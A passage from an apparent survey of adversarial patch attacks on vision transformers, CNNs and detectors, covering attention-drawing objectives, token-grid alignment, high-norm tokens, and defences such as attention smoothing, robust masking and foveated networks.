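| Network | Clean | Corner, ordinary objective | Corner, with attention objective | Centre, ordinary objective | Centre, with attention objective |
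|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – | 31.1% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 11.7% |
| ViT-B, 384×384 input | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 input | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 45.9% |

A patch covering 0.5% of the image was enough to fool ViT-B almost every time. Even an 8×8-pixel corner patch, with a quarter of that area, reduced its accuracy to 50.1%.

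However, the ordinary objective had already reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1% in the table, so the attention objective was not the main reason. The ordinary objective was this effective because these attacks used momentum, which carries part of each optimisation step into the next. Without momentum, the attention objective mattered more, lowering accuracy with the patch in the corner from 13.5% to 2.6%.

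The gap between ViT-B and DeiT-B shows that training matters too. With the larger input, DeiT-B kept more of its accuracy than ResNet-50 when the patch was in the centre. But the patch covered only 0.17% of that input, so the comparison favours the transformer.

A comparison with *Patch-Fool* (2022) tests the explanation about gradients. That paper also describes patches that attract attention, but its attack increases the attention weights after softmax, where the gradient can be tiny. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested this objective with their own optimiser and patch position, ViT-B classified 17.5% of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% under their own objective. They left out the step in which the original attack chooses the patch's position, so the result compares the two objectives, not the complete attacks.

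The effect was strongest in DETR, an object detector in which a transformer processes the feature map of a CNN. Lovisotto and colleagues put a 64×64-pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and ignored detections that mostly overlapped it. An ordinary attack reduced the mAP of the ResNet-101 version from 54.4% to 31.8%, and adding the attention objective reduced it to 2.1%. The attention objective alone, which does not use the detector's predictions, also gave 2.1%. The ResNet-50 version was more robust, with an mAP of 21.0% under the combined attack. The test used only 100 images, but the drop for ResNet-101 is far too large to be due to chance.

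Saha and colleagues found that a corner patch loses its effect on a detector when the receptive fields are too narrow to include both the patch and the objects. Attention over the whole image, by contrast, connects every object to the patch in a single layer.

### How much depends on the token grid?

In both comparisons with CNNs, the patch covered exactly one token, which gave the attacker an advantage that works only against transformers. If a 16×16-pixel patch lies halfway between tokens in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four tokens, and the attacker controls none of them completely. Only one of the 256 possible offsets lines up with the grid.

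When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random positions, regardless of the grid, its success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. That is still well above the 30.6% for ResNet-50, so alignment with the grid explains only part of the transformer's disadvantage.

They also moved finished patches without re-optimising them. On the smaller DeiT-tiny, patches still worked almost 30% of the time when moved sideways by exactly one token, but less than 3% of the time when moved by one pixel. On ResNet-18, both figures were below 1%. A transformer therefore responds to a patch in much the same way on any token, as long as the pixels inside the token stay the same. This is a form of translation equivariance with a step of 16 pixels, similar to the 32-pixel step that ResNet-50 gets from its stride.

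A printed sticker is unlikely to line up with the token grid, so the results for single tokens are a poor guide to physical attacks. Alignment matters less for larger patches, because any square at least 31 pixels wide contains a whole token wherever it lies. A 31-pixel square covers only 1.9% of a 224×224 image. The attacker would still have to make the pattern work at different offsets, as Brown and colleagues did by optimising over random positions.

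The patch's position also affects the comparison. Patches near the centre harmed CNNs more, even when Gu and colleagues used photographs with the object in a corner. They suggest that central pixels can affect more of a CNN's features than pixels at the edge. DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere. Testing patches only in a corner therefore makes CNNs look more robust than they are, as shown by the drop from 49.0% to 31.1% for ResNet-50.

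### Attention attacks in 2026

*DRIFT* (2026) shows an adversarial patch drawing attention in π0, another vision-language-action model for robots. The paper measured how much attention went from the word "bowl" in the instruction to each part of the image. The patch region covered 3.5% of the image tokens and received 1.7% of the attention without the patch. With the patch, it received 28% to 33% during the first three steps of a failed attempt.

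This shows that a patch can redirect attention in a current robot model, but not that the redirection caused the failure. A patch could attract attention and still cause the failure in some other way.

Some kinds of attention are harder to attack than others. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that attacks like the one by Lovisotto and colleagues need global attention, in which every token is compared with every other. Many newer detectors use deformable attention, which samples only a few learned positions. Other researchers have adapted the attack to deformable attention by using two patches, one that shifts the sampling positions of nearby tokens and another that contains the harmful pattern at the new positions. *Corrupting Attention* disturbs attention without a patch, by faintly perturbing the whole image.

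### Making attention more robust

If a patch succeeds by taking most of the weight, limiting that weight should help. Gu and colleagues tried this by smoothing attention, which means dividing all scores by a temperature $T$ before softmax. In their tests, smoothing made the transformer more robust and hardly reduced its accuracy on clean images. In the banana example, a temperature of 4 lowers the patch's weight from 99.7% to 71.6%. But smoothing doesn't set an upper limit, because an attacker who can quadruple the patch's score gets the weight back.

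In *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (2021), Mu and Wagner instead replaced the attention layer's weighted average with a step that masks tokens it identifies as outliers. This applies the idea behind PatchGuard's robust masking inside the network, where each token collects information from the others.

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) limits the largest attention weights directly and drops some attention at random. It reports that this makes networks that label every pixel more robust to several patch attacks. It also finds that networks with a wider effective receptive field were more vulnerable, which makes sense for this task, because a patch has to reach distant pixels to change their labels. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) tries to separate the tokens affected by a patch from the rest and randomly transforms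 the affected ones.

A limit on each weight still doesn't amount to a proof. Suppose a patch covers one token and no other token may give it more than 5% of its attention. After one layer, up to 5% of every other token's content can come from the patch. In the next layer, these tokens pass some of it on to each other. If each layer only mixed the tokens' contents and the patch's token kept its own, the patch's share after 12 layers could reach

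$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%$$

Real layers do more than mix, so the figure only illustrates how an effect can build up. This buildup also explains why PatchCURE restricts which tokens can exchange information, instead of only limiting how much they exchange.

### Do high-norm tokens make patches worse?

Large vision transformers produce a few tokens with very long vectors even without an adversarial attack. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied these tokens mainly in DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. In the largest version, 2.37% of tokens had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most had a norm below 100. The high-norm tokens appeared mostly in uniform background areas, and only in large models after long training.

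The high-norm tokens contained little information about their own part of the image. A simple classifier identified a token's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. Yet the type of aircraft in a photograph could be identified from a single high-norm token with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative tokens to store information about the whole image. When they trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, for this purpose, the high-norm tokens disappeared from the image.

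*DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm tokens appeared again, mostly in the background, in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Adding registers removed them, while changing the attention mechanism left some in place.

A normal high-norm token has lost most of its local content, unlike the large features that a patch causes in ResNet-50, which contain the patch's own false evidence.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, used this loss of content to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone writes the name of a wrong class on an object. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP, a transformer trained on images and their captions, were responsible for the high norms. By changing the activity of such neurons, they could move the high norms to any token they chose. On about 1,000 photographs, moving the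 high norms onto the text reduced the attack's success rate on the related model CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%.

Covering the text with a plain colour worked just as well, at 7.6%, so the high-norm tokens acted as a mask. Jiang and colleagues also had to locate the text first, using text-recognition software. An optimised patch usually contains no readable text, so anyone using this defence would have to guess where the patch was, as with the early masking methods.

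Jiang and colleagues' work also suggests a risk in applying CNN defences to transformers. When they switched off the neurons responsible for the long vectors, instead of moving those neurons' activity to another token, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. A method like Feature Norm Clipping, which shortens all long vectors, might therefore damage a transformer that relies on a few of them.

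*Robustness Tokens* (2025) comes closest to linking high norms to attacks. It adds secret extra tokens to a trained transformer, and larger models benefited most. The researchers' intuition is that attacks exploit the unusually large activations of these models and that the extra tokens restore normal values. However, the attacks didn't take the secret tokens into account. There is no clear evidence yet that adversarial patches depend on the high-norm tokens found in ordinary images, or that registers protect against patches.

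High attention doesn't always mean high influence either. Many transformers have attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the image shows. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), the value of such a token is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the output. When the researchers removed sinks among the image tokens of vision-language models with full attention, the attention maps changed but the answers stayed nearly the same. Results like those in *DRIFT* therefore call for caution. To show that a patch works through attention, researchers need to change the attention and measure whether the answer changes, as Gu and colleagues did with smoothing.

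### Networks with a simulated fovea

A foveated network processes an image from one or more chosen points, called fixations. In designs modelled on the retina, it samples pixels densely around the fixation and more sparsely further out. If it keeps every pixel near the fixation but only every fourth pixel in each direction at the edge, a 32×32-pixel patch there provides 64 samples instead of 1,024.

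*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) uses "foveation" more loosely, to mean applying an ordinary CNN to a selected region of the image. This changes the object's size and position in the network's input. CNNs tolerate such changes in familiar objects fairly well, but the adversarial perturbation no longer fits the network, so it had less effect. The paper suggests that combining several fixations might make a system even more robust.

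In 2020, Manish Vuyyuru and colleagues tested two mechanisms based on biological vision. They built networks that sampled the image unevenly, as the retina does, and networks that used a range of receptive field sizes around each fixation. Both mechanisms made the networks more robust to small perturbations.

These results may not carry over to patches, which neither study tested. The 2015 explanation depends on the perturbation failing when its size or position changes, but Brown and colleagues optimised their patch to keep working despite such changes. A patch can also have large areas of strong colour that remain visible after coarse sampling. There may be no thorough test yet of a foveated network against patches.

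Using several fixations doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the network has to combine the results. Suppose it looks at five places and averages the logits. In four views, "banana" leads "toaster" by 5 points, but in the view centred on the patch, "toaster" leads by 40. The toaster wins by 20 points in total, for the same reason that a few extreme positions can decide the average in ResNet-50. If each view had one vote, the banana would win four to one, but the benefit would come as much from the voting as from the fovea.

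### Looking at several resolutions

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, takes a related approach. Its network receives the same image at several resolutions, with some noise added, and combines predictions from several layers so that no single extreme prediction dominates. The defence initially did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that change an image only faintly. Attacks on the defence also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which suggested that the network relied on meaningful features.

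*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), an independent evaluation, found that the defence was much less robust to attacks adapted to it than first reported. It also found that the original tests suffered from gradient masking, meaning the network's gradients gave the attacker poor guidance even though harmful changes existed.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* disputes this evaluation, arguing that adaptive attacks on this kind of model contained errors. The defence's exact robustness to faint perturbations is therefore uncertain, but the original figures are clearly not reliable enough to build on.

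Using lower resolutions has a more basic limitation against patches, because a patch that covers 2% of the image at full resolution also covers 2% at every lower resolution. Shrinking the image removes fine detail, and Bagley and colleagues found that mixing neighbouring colours probably weakens many patches. But their patches with larger single-coloured areas lost less of their effect, so an attacker could design one patch to work at all the resolutions.

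### A gaze can be drawn to the patch

A foveated network also needs a rule for where to look, and a rule that favours salient regions may lead it to the patch. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* suggests that people may be robust partly because they look at salient regions and see the background at low resolution. The salient region is usually the object when the perturbation is faint, but a bright patch on a table may be more salient than the banana next to it, which the network would then see at low resolution.

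How likely the gaze is to land on the patch depends on how the network measures salience. Hayes found that influential pixels clustered around the patch, while the gradient maps by Karmon and colleagues rarely located it. A rule based on colour contrast would probably select most printed patches but might miss Dutta and Zhang's nearly invisible ones.

Learning where to look could make a network more vulnerable. If it chooses its fixations with learned weights, an attacker with access to those weights can optimise a patch to attract the gaze, much as Lovisotto and colleagues optimised theirs to attract attention. The attacker could also steer the gaze away from an object, without having to change how the network classifies the object.

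The patch can't influence where fixed or random fixations land, but some will miss the object and some may land on the patch by chance. Even a fixation far from the patch usually leaves a coarse version of it in view, so the patch may still influence the answer. Only a crop that leaves the patch out completely can rule this out.
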